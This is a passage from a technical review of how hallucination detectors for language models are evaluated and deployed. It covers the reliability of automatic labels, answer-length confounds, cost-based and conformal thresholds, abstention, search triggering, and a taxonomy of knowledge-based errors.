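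These comparisons used small or old checkers. Most have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the strongest, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. The gaps between methods, and even their order, may differ for current models. Reasoning is the most likely to move up the ranking, because it greatly improved fact recall in the strong models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

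## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels that mark each answer or claim as true or false, so it can only be as accurate as those labels. Most researchers produce the labels automatically. They take questions with short reference answers, have a model answer them, and use a formula or another model to compare each answer with the reference, which the detector never sees. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used automatic labels. Only 23% of those checked the labels against human judgement.

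### Labels from word overlap

One common formula, ROUGE-L, comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}.$$

Researchers often label an answer a hallucination when its word-overlap score against a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example in which a model says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and that it came out in 1813. The answer has 12 words and the reference is just "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes. When the reference is a single word, every answer of more than five words fails, even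 if it is correct.

In the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three sets. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini were each used to label the answers by comparing them with reference answers. Three people then rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. They agreed with 40.1% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 73.6% of GPT-4o mini's. Each method flagged 95.7% of the answers that the raters rejected.

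The researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't show how well either performs on ordinary answers. The sample must also include some answers on which they agreed, because otherwise only one method would have caught each wrong answer and the two recall figures would add up to 100%. The full set also suggests that ROUGE is far too strict, since it marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct.

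The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open under both kinds of label, when the models answered without solved examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

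The paper says perplexity's score falls by 45.9% on Mistral's answers, but it divides the loss of 0.268 by the lower score. As a share of the starting score, the fall is 31%. This is still enough to change the ranking, since perplexity looks slightly better than semantic entropy with ROUGE labels but much worse with judge labels.

Semantic entropy was less affected. Its average over the three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. Perplexity also changed little for Llama, so how much ROUGE labels distort the scores depends on both the detector and the model that wrote the answers.

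### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in Mistral's answers detected hallucinations better than any of the six detectors in the study, because ROUGE's formula has the answer's length in its denominator. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts raised an AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length still carried some information under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With five solved examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, length scored 0.721 and the other two both scored above 0.77. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), however, found that length did well under labels based on word overlap or embeddings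 but ranked last under labels from a model judge. Length is therefore a useful baseline, and a detector that can't beat it may not be picking up anything about factual accuracy.

In some datasets, answer length predicts the label even when every label is correct. In HaluEval, a widely used benchmark separate from the HaluEval2 set that Liu and colleagues used, true answers are mostly short names and false ones are long sentences. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluEval's 10,000 answers. Keeping equal numbers of true and false answers at every length lowered this to 0.500, but left only 1,108 answers. Wording can also predict the label. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a score based only on the words in the answers reached 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

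### What the judge counts as an error

Replacing ROUGE with a model judge helps only if the judge applies the right criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false statement. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* fails the first test, because the reference, "1813", doesn't mention Jane Austen, but it passes the second.

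To measure the difference, they collected 900 answers from three small models and had a person label them for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81. The researchers then gave seven model judges a prompt for each criterion. These are the totals for four of them, adding up the published counts for the three sets of answers:

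| Judge | Correct answers rejected, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers rejected, factual prompt | False answers missed, faithfulness prompt | False answers missed, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 of 499 | 76 | 4 of 401 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the correct answers under the faithfulness prompt and 15% under the factual one. A control experiment with GPT-5-mini showed that the change of criterion caused the improvement, not the longer, more structured prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, so two strong judges can produce very different benchmarks from the same instruction. Llama 3 8B missed 65% of the false answers even with the factual prompt, which makes it a poor source of labels under either criterion.

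ROUGE also did badly here, but in the opposite direction. Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold for each model, which lowered it from the usual 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.07. ROUGE then rejected only 63 correct answers but accepted 195 false ones, nearly half of all the false answers. No threshold can fix this, because the score depends so heavily on length.

### How wrong labels change the ranking of detectors

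A little algebra shows what label errors do to AUROC. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers labelled false are really true, and a share $b$ of those labelled true are really false. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{real}} - 0.5).$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a detector with a real AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.78 and one with 0.60 scores 0.57, so the better detector loses four times as much. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) confirms the direction of the effect on questions with retrieved documents, where flipping 15% of the labels at random made detectors look worse than they were. This kind of error doesn't change the detectors' ranking, at least on a large enough test set.

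Labeling errors that correlate with detectors' scores can change how the detectors rank. If the labels wrongly count long answers as false, a detector that gives long answers high hallucination scores will look better than it is.

Ilia and Aziz measured the combined effect using answers from four small models to 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from a set that includes ambiguous ones. They compared seven detectors under human labels and many kinds of automatic label. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, stated confidence was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Its AUROC averaged 0.11 lower with good automatic judges (F1 above 0.7) and 0.22 lower with middling ones. The worst detector in that setting lost at most 0.07. With poor judges, the best detector often fell to between fourth and sixth place. Even judges with similar F1 scores produced different rankings of the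 detectors, because they mislabeled different answers.

No method did best overall when scored against human labels. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, three methods each came first three times: P(True), stated confidence, and the share of new answers that don't contradict the original. Some form of sequence probability came first in the other three combinations, and semantic entropy never did. Each combination had only about 100 answers, so chance could explain many of these wins.

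### Labels inside long answers

Labels for long answers may also need to identify which part is wrong. In their medical data, Liu and colleagues checked every sentence and claim that GPT-4 marked false, but they don't describe checking those it marked true. Errors that GPT-4 missed may therefore still be labeled true. Missing 30 false sentences would mislabel only 0.5% of the sentences in the test set, but about 11% of the false ones.

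The gliclazide answer shows that sentence labels and claim labels can conflict. The dataset marks the answer's fourth sentence false but both claims drawn from it true, including the one that names glargine. If a sentence's score is the highest score among its claims, no checker can agree with all three labels, because it can flag the sentence only by giving a high score to a claim labeled true. That score is then a correct detection in a test on sentences and a false alarm in a test on claims. A checker could also accept the glargine claim because it is true of glargine, and so miss an error about gliclazide.

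The expert's comment on this answer says that patients should take gliclazide before each meal, whereas Liu and colleagues cite NHS advice to take it with food. Both rule out taking it regardless of meals, so the label for the whole answer holds either way. But a chatbot that recommended taking the tablet before meals would be right according to the expert, while someone following the NHS advice might mark it wrong.

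### Too few correct answers, too many easy claims

Some datasets contain almost no error-free answers. In the FActScore test split that Liu and colleagues used, 95.7% of the 323 biographies contain an error, which leaves about 14 without one. Each of those 14 accounts for a fourteenth of the AUROC for whole answers, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the result by 0.07. For a detector that guesses, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

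$$\sqrt{\frac{309 + 14 + 1}{12 \times 309 \times 14}} \approx 0.08,$$

so about 95% of guessing detectors would score between 0.35 and 0.65. The published scores run from 0.344 to 0.572. They therefore say almost nothing about which method is better at judging whole biographies, and an F1 score would be no help, since flagging every answer gives 0.98. The sentence scores are much more stable because 54% of the 2,477 sentences are false. They range from 0.453 to 0.536, so every method was close to guessing on this dataset.

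When claims are so easy that nearly every method has an AUROC close to 100, the dataset is saturated and can't show which method is better. One example is Cities, the set of template statements that place a city in a country. With Llama 3.1 8B as the checker, Vazhentsev and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.6 on Cities for stated verdicts and 95.8 for sequence probability. On real-world claims from AVeriTeC, the same methods scored 62.9 and 67.4.

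Including such datasets in an average can also exaggerate a method's lead. Llama's stated verdicts beat sequence probability by an average of 3.0 points over all nine datasets, but by only 0.8 without the three built from templates (Cities, Companies and CounterFact).

Vazhentsev and colleagues also suspect contamination, because researchers have used these datasets repeatedly while designing their methods. Their main example is a trained probe that reached 99.9 on Cities, the dataset on which its inventors introduced it, but only 56 to 57 on claims from long answers. The probe also scored 82.1 on CounterFact, higher than any other small-model method, so their statement that it performed poorly on every other dataset goes too far. CounterFact uses templates, as Cities does, so the probe may suit short, regular statements. A model has probably also read many times which country a city is in,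 so high scores on Cities don't prove contamination.

### Judges that share the checker's mistakes

A checker's score can also be too high if the model judge makes some of the same mistakes. Suppose a set contains 100 false claims, and the checker catches 60. If the judge labels 20 of the 40 missed claims true and the other 80 claims false, the checker's measured recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%.

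*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models graded other models, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was largest when the two models came from the same provider or family. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), warns that a GPT judge may miss errors in clinical text by GPT models for this reason. The medical data used by Liu and colleagues carries some of this risk, since GPT-4 labelled the sentences and GPT-4o mini was one of the checkers. However, experts had already decided which answers contained errors.

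Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Comparing the judges' answers can't reveal these cases because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, consistent shared errors produce no contradictions.

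The risk is much smaller when the judge has a reliable reference and a short answer to compare with it. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), models put their final answer in a box, and a hand check of 100 outputs found one error by the judge. Vazhentsev and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label claims written by Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of their checkers, but the larger model could consult documents. The risk is greater when the judge works from memory, because it then relies on the same kind of knowledge as the checker it is grading.

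### What a sound test would include

For a checker without retrieval, the labels should measure factual correctness, and the labeling instructions should say that a true detail missing from the reference is not an error. At least two people with access to sources should label a random sample, including answers that an automatic judge accepts. For long answers, they should compare each claim with its original sentence and correct any claim whose meaning changed during splitting, such as the one about glargine.

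If a model judge supplies the remaining labels, it should come from a different family than the checker and have access to references. Ilia and Aziz recommend testing whether the judge ranks the detectors as people do, because its accuracy alone doesn't show this. They found that relatively few human labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. Those labels also give the judge's rates of correct and false alarms, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses in its estimates instead of treating every verdict as true.

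The test set needs enough answers with errors and enough without. If the two groups are the same size, each needs about 185 answers to reduce the standard deviation of a guessing detector's AUROC to 0.03. Results should include a confidence interval, separate scores for each dataset, and baselines that use only the answer's length and wording.

Contamination is harder to avoid. One approach is to write new claims about older facts, with false versions that resemble real chatbot errors, and keep them private until the methods are final. This is better than using claims about events after a model's training, which would not be in its training data but which a checker without retrieval could not be expected to verify.

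## How is a score turned into a decision?

A system needs a threshold to act on a hallucination score, and Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated one. Calibration requires labelled examples, so most "training-free" detectors still need labels in use. A reviewer who reads only the highest-scoring answers needs no labels, but can't know how many errors the rest contain.

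The labelled examples also have to resemble the real material, especially in how common errors are. In *HalluScan*, a threshold tuned on a dataset where 2.5% of answers were wrong gave an F1 of 0.41 on open-domain questions, where errors are common. A threshold tuned on those questions gave 0.82, but flagging every answer would have scored at least 0.85.

### What a moderate AUROC means in practice

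With Qwen2.5 on the English medical set, SelfElicit and the direct question have almost the same AUROC for whole answers, 0.667 and 0.665. Liu and colleagues also counted how many of the 812 answers each method flagged; 200 of the 812 were wrong.

| | SelfElicit | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 200) | 176 | 135 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 612) | 351 | 482 |
| Precision | 33% | 22% |
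| False-alarm rate | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught by flagging equally many at random | 130 | 152 |
| Error rate among answers not flagged | 8% | 33% |

The false alarms, like the caught errors, are counted in whole answers. No method has more than 612 false alarms, and SelfElicit's counts give an F1 of 0.484, close to its main result for answers (0.479) and far from its result for sentences (0.282).

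SelfElicit flagged 527 answers, about two-thirds of the total. A reviewer would find errors in a third of them, compared with 24.6% of all answers. The answers it passed are more useful, since their error rate is a third of the overall rate.

The direct question and the seven other baselines all caught fewer errors than random flagging would have, so the mismatch between these counts and the AUROCs isn't limited to HistoryIO. The direct question's counts also imply an F1 of 0.330, not the 0.466 in the main results. Liu and colleagues don't state which threshold produced the counts. SelfElicit's row better shows what an AUROC of two-thirds means in practice, and SelfElicit's lead over the direct question is probably exaggerated.

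The clinical expert who picked out the high-risk errors also graded the rest:

| Severity | Examples | SelfElicit caught | Direct question caught | ChatProtect caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (50 answers) | Side effects, how long to take a drug | 86% | 48% | 76% |
| Medium (89) | Normal ranges, symptoms | 87% | 72% | 80% |
| Low (61) | Supplements, weight of a pill | 92% | 77% | 89% |

All three methods were worst at catching high-risk errors. For SelfElicit the gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the direct question missed more than half of the high-risk errors and only about a quarter of the others. AUROC and F1 would not show this, because they count every error equally.

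### Choosing a threshold by cost

Liu and colleagues chose thresholds for the best F1, which takes no account of what each kind of mistake costs. If a false alarm costs $C_A$, a missed error costs $C_M$, and $p$ is the probability that an answer is wrong, flagging it is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_M}.$$

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated.

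The same reasoning shows when SelfElicit's decisions were better than flagging every answer or flagging none. If each false alarm does one unit of harm and each missed error does $r$ units, SelfElicit's mistakes do $351 + 24r$ units of harm, compared with 612 for flagging every answer and $200r$ for flagging none. SelfElicit does the least harm only when $r$ is between about 2 and 11. Missing a dangerous side effect is surely worse than eleven unnecessary checks, so a hospital would do better to review every answer or lower the threshold.

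An earlier method, described by Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, turns a raw score into a calibrated probability and then applies a threshold that reflects the risks. Calibrating with a single temperature would correct all scores in the same way, but a model may be overconfident about medicine and not about geography. The method therefore sorts questions and answers into overlapping groups by meaning, finds the group with the largest calibration error, corrects its scores, and repeats until every group's error is small.

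The effect of calibration was measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. For P(True) with a Mistral model, calibration lowered the score from 0.385 to 0.198 on HaluEval's summaries and from 0.247 to 0.182 on TriviaQA. On FEVER, a set of claims with source documents, the score was already 0.074 before calibration and barely changed.

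Valentin and colleagues also combined several scores by logistic regression, choosing the best combination for a given number of model calls. On TriviaQA, P(True) plus a few new answers did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT did with nine. Their experiments used 80% of each dataset as labelled data, about 14,000 answers for TriviaQA, though they describe the amount required as small. They used a neutral threshold throughout, so they didn't test how well the method works when one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other.

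### Limiting false alarms

Another option is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) does this for several scores at once. Each score measures disagreement among 20 sampled answers to a prompt. The scores include versions of semantic entropy and the word overlap between answers.

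The method starts with a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, it asks how unusual each score would be among them. If $n$ is the number of calibration prompts, $s_{i,j}$ is score $j$ for calibration prompt $i$, and $t_j$ is the same score for the new prompt, the conformal p-value is

$$q_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{i,j} \ge t_j\}}{1 + n}.$$

A small value means that few correctly answered prompts look as suspicious as this one. With one score, an alarm whenever $q \le 0.1$ would go off for about 10% of correctly answered prompts. With five independent scores, the chance that at least one of them goes off is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The method therefore uses stricter thresholds. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any rank $j$,

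$$q_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a slack term that protects against an unlucky calibration set. The thresholds rise with rank, so several moderately unusual scores can raise an alarm together.

Suppose there are five scores, 99 calibration prompts, a target of 10% and no slack. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15$ is 2.283, so the first threshold is $0.1/2.283/5$, or 0.0088. A prompt about gliclazide might give these results:

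| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0088 | No |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0175 | No |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0263 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.0350 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.0438 | No |

The third row triggers the alarm. No single score could have triggered it, because even a score higher than all 99 calibration scores has a p-value of 1/100, which is above the first threshold of 0.0088. One extreme score would be enough only with at least 114 calibration prompts. Two scores with p-values of 0.01 would be enough here, since the second threshold is 0.0175.

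This example shows only the arithmetic, because 99 prompts are too few to guarantee that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$. With five scores and 1,000 calibration prompts, the paper's condition requires a slack of nearly 3 for a 90% probability, which makes every threshold almost four times as strict.

The guarantee covers correctly answered prompts similar to those in the calibration set. Li and colleagues say that a less diverse calibration set mainly reduces the number of errors caught. But if users start asking harder questions, even correct answers may vary more and trigger more false alarms. Pooling two question sets for calibration barely changed AUROC on either, but that experiment didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a third set.

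It also doesn't limit missed errors or guarantee that most alarms are correct. If a detector catches 75% of errors and has a 10% false-alarm rate, 71% of its alarms are correct when 25% of prompts lead to errors, but only 28% are correct when 5% do.

The verdict also applies to the whole prompt. It predicts whether the model is likely to go wrong on a question, so it can't identify the wrong sentence in the gliclazide answer. The model counts as "correct" on a prompt when at least 18 of the 20 samples (16 on one dataset) share enough words with a reference answer. This kind of label rejects many correct long answers. Prompts with such answers never enter the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

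Li and colleagues compared the combined method with its individual scores on three sets of questions and four models, adjusting each to a false-alarm rate of 10%. The combined method caught 72% to 90% of the prompts labelled as errors and beat the best single score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.01 to 5.6 percentage points. Its main advantage is that users don't have to know in advance which score will work. On HaluEval, averaging the scores did almost as well for two of the four models.

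Combining scores helps less when many of them are bad. When Qwen3-4B answered questions about supplied passages, two scores ranked prompts worse than guessing, and the combination caught 41% of errors, compared with 58% for word overlap alone. On school maths problems, where correct solutions can differ widely, word overlap also caught more errors than the combination, 33% versus 18% for one model and 64% versus 44% for another.

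### What to do after an alarm

The system can send a flagged answer to a person, withhold it, or search for evidence. Sending it to a person is the safest choice for medical advice, but the workload depends on how many answers are flagged. At SelfElicit's threshold, a clinician would have to read 65% of all answers, and 24 wrong ones would still reach patients without review.

Abstaining, which means withholding the answer, needs no reviewer. With SelfElicit's decisions, patients would see 285 of the 812 answers. The share of wrong answers among those they see would fall from 24.6% to 8.4%, but they would also miss 351 correct answers.

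Abstention should be judged by the error rate among the answers users see, and a limit on false alarms doesn't control that rate. The detector in the earlier example flags 10% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. If a quarter of all answers are wrong, about 8% of the answers it doesn't flag are wrong. If 70% of all answers are wrong, 39% of the unflagged ones are.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among accepted answers directly. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) has the same aim and tunes its threshold on held-out examples, but it offers no formal guarantee, since the questions users ask may differ from those examples.

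A system in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) decides when to abstain by combining repeated answers, rewordings of the question and an instruction to refuse when support is lacking. It needs about 22 model calls per question in its standard setting. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it withheld answers to 10% of the questions it could have answered, and its agreement check still let confident fabrications through.

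### When is a search worth its cost?

Searching lets the system give more answers, but it reintroduces the delays and irrelevant results of retrieval. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) points out that a model that searches too rarely fills gaps in its knowledge with made-up information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that retrieval helps when it removes more uncertainty than it adds.

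Suppose a search corrects 60% of a checker's wrong verdicts but overturns 5% of its right ones. Among 1,000 claims where 5% of the verdicts are wrong, searching corrects 30 verdicts and spoils about 48, so it lowers accuracy overall. Among 1,000 claims where 40% are wrong, it corrects 240 and spoils 30. A retrieval-free check can be useful for deciding when to search, even if its verdicts aren't accurate enough to use alone, because it only has to separate these two groups.

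*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes PCC, a fact-checking method built on this idea. PCC calculates two numbers for each claim before deciding whether to search.

Certainty is the gap between the total probabilities of "True" and "False" as the verdict. However, certainty is set to 1 if the two most likely tokens express the same verdict, which can hide a close decision. For example, if "True" and "true" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.26, and "False" and "false" have 0.24 and 0.20, the gap is 0.12 but the certainty is 1.

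To measure consistency, the model generates several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. An inference model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and the consistency score is one minus the average estimate. If the model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, its explanations will state this even when the prompt assumes the capital is Sydney, so the two sets agree. If its explanations support whichever assumption it is given, the two sets contradict each other and the score is low. Vague explanations also score high because they don't contradict each other.

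Two thresholds then divide the claims into four groups:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

Wang and colleagues compared PCC with SAFE and with FIRE, which also decides for itself whether to search, but relies on the model's stated confidence. These are the F1 scores with GPT-4o, for true claims first and false claims second:

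| Dataset | SAFE | FIRE | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| FELM (claims by language models) | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.68 |
| HoVER (claims that combine four facts) | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.76 |

SciFact and HoVER had fewer than 200 claims each, so gains of 0.03 or 0.04 could be due to chance, though the gains on HoVER are larger. PCC also searches more thoroughly when a claim is difficult, which could explain some of its lead, but it still did better than FIRE when both used the same search module. The most striking result was with the older model GPT-3.5-turbo on FELM, where F1 for false claims rose from 0.23 with FIRE to 0.66 with PCC.

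The case for using both numbers is weaker. Across five models and three datasets, PCC's combined score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 comparisons. But consistency alone had the lowest error in nine comparisons, while the combined score had the lowest in only five.

The evidence for the choice of search is also mixed. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, searching for the conflict beat the repeated search on all three datasets, raising F1 on FELM from 0.55 to 0.67. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the repeated search did better on all three according to the paper's text, but its table shows this only for FELM.

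More searching doesn't necessarily help. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), FIRE's developers found that forcing extra searches raised the cost without improving accuracy, and another study found that accuracy levelled off after about three searches.

Wang and colleagues report better verdicts with PCC but not how many searches it avoided, so their results don't show whether it saves time. With three explanations on each side, PCC has to generate six texts and run 18 comparisons with the inference model for every claim before any search begins. The simple search that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested took about a second per claim, so for short claims PCC could take longer than the search it avoids. It makes more sense as a way to avoid a slower system like ClaimCheck, which took about a minute per claim.

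Setting the two thresholds raises the problem of labels again. Wang and colleagues chose them from the distribution of scores, and they warn that fixed values may not carry over to other models or subjects. The threshold for answering from memory needs the most care, because a misconception firmly ingrained in the model can score high on both measures, and the system will then never look it up.

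## What must a model know about itself for each family to work?

A checker without retrieval depends on three assumptions about the model that gives the verdict: it has learned the fact the claim is about, it can spot an error it might have written itself, and it is less confident when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it may have learned that patients take gliclazide with a meal, and give that answer when asked about meals, yet fail to recognize the error and answer "True" when given the claim that the drug can be taken at any time of day. Another model may have learned nothing about the timing and still give "True" a probability of 95%, so its confidence doesn't reflect its lack of knowledge.

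Only a model's knowledge of its limits is knowledge about itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that judging whether an answer is correct requires knowledge about the world, even if the model wrote the answer, while judging whether the model can answer a question requires knowledge about the model. Much of what looks like self-examination therefore tests what the model has learned about subjects such as medicine or geography.

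### What each family assumes

Calibration-based scoring relies heavily on recognition, because the model must give its verdict at once. The probability of "False" must also be higher for false claims than for true ones, and it must match the real error rate if the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Awareness of limits can work against this method, because an invented claim gets a low hallucination score if the model correctly answers "Not sure". Using one minus the probability of "True" as the score would avoid this, but it would also flag true claims about subjects the model has barely encountered.

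Context-enhanced checking also needs the model to use true premises and resist false ones. A model can have the relevant fact but still lack this ability. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B abandoned most of its consistent, correct verdicts when given false evidence.

With reasoning and self-questioning, the model doesn't have to recognise the error at once, as long as it can recall the fact another way, such as by answering an open question about when to take the tablet. But the model writes an intermediate answer whether or not it knows the fact, and an invented answer can contradict a true claim or support a false one. The model therefore has to express doubt in its intermediate answers as well as in its verdict.

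Resampling requires the least self-knowledge. The model doesn't need to have the right answer or assess the claim. Its answers only need to agree when it has the relevant knowledge and vary when it doesn't. The researcher infers the model's limits by comparing the answers, without asking the model about them.

### Four kinds of error

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort a model's errors by whether it has the right knowledge and whether it was certain of the wrong answer:

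| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To find out what a model knows, the researchers asked it each question six times, taking the most likely answer once and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 the other five times. The prompt contained three solved examples. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference exactly, and as not knowing it if none did. They left out the 3% to 5% of questions where only some responses matched. By this test, Llama 3.1 8B knew the answers to 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

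They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and one solved example instead of three. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a user asking for help, and one described two students who only needed a pass mark. The three base models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

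"Knowledge" here means the ability to give an answer repeatedly in one format. Some of the new errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the new introduction. A model that fails six times may still have encoded the fact, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge. Calderon and colleagues recovered encoded facts like this by letting models think.

They tested their division with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones and added the difference to 48 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should mainly correct errors where the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of those errors and 5% to 7% of the others.

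The difference supports the division but doesn't settle it, because steering failed on about four out of five errors that the model supposedly had the knowledge to avoid. Those errors also appeared only after a change of prompt, so almost any disturbance might reverse them. Steering with random vectors would help test this.

The three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each was set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, 9% to 43% counted as confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

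That range is a share of the errors made despite knowledge, which were only about 4% to 11% of the known questions for the base models with the natural-sounding prompts. Multiplying the two ranges puts confident errors at very roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions a model could answer. Errors from missing knowledge were far more common in this test. For each TriviaQA question that Llama got wrong despite knowing the answer, it had failed about nine others all six times. The balance may well be different for the strongest models, which had encoded nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

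Confident errors could still depend on how the prompt happens to be worded. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), compared the errors that models made under two prompts, the story about the students and a child's request for help with a school project. It measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the confident errors overlapped by 27%, while random subsets of its errors of the same size overlapped by 3.6%.

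If the two sets are equally large, an overlap of 27% means that about 43% of the confident errors under one prompt were also confident errors under the other. Across six models, two datasets and three measures, the overlap ran from 7% to 36% and always exceeded the random figure, so the errors are not just noise. But many of them disappear or become less certain when the wording changes, so rewording the prompt has a fair chance of exposing them.

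### Which family could catch each kind?

The next table is based on reasoning about how the methods work, not on measurements. It assumes the same model writes and checks the answer.

| Error | Direct question | Added context | Reasoning or questions | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge, certain | Possible, since the prompt is new | Possible, but the error may mislead the checker | Good chance if the question hides the error | Poor, unless the question is reworded |
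| Has the knowledge, uncertain | Good chance | Good with true premises, risky with false ones | Good chance | Good chance |
| Lacks the knowledge, uncertain | Weak, especially with "Not sure" | Only if something in the context conflicts with the claim | Weak, though an invented answer may differ from the claim | Good chance |
| Lacks the knowledge, certain | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

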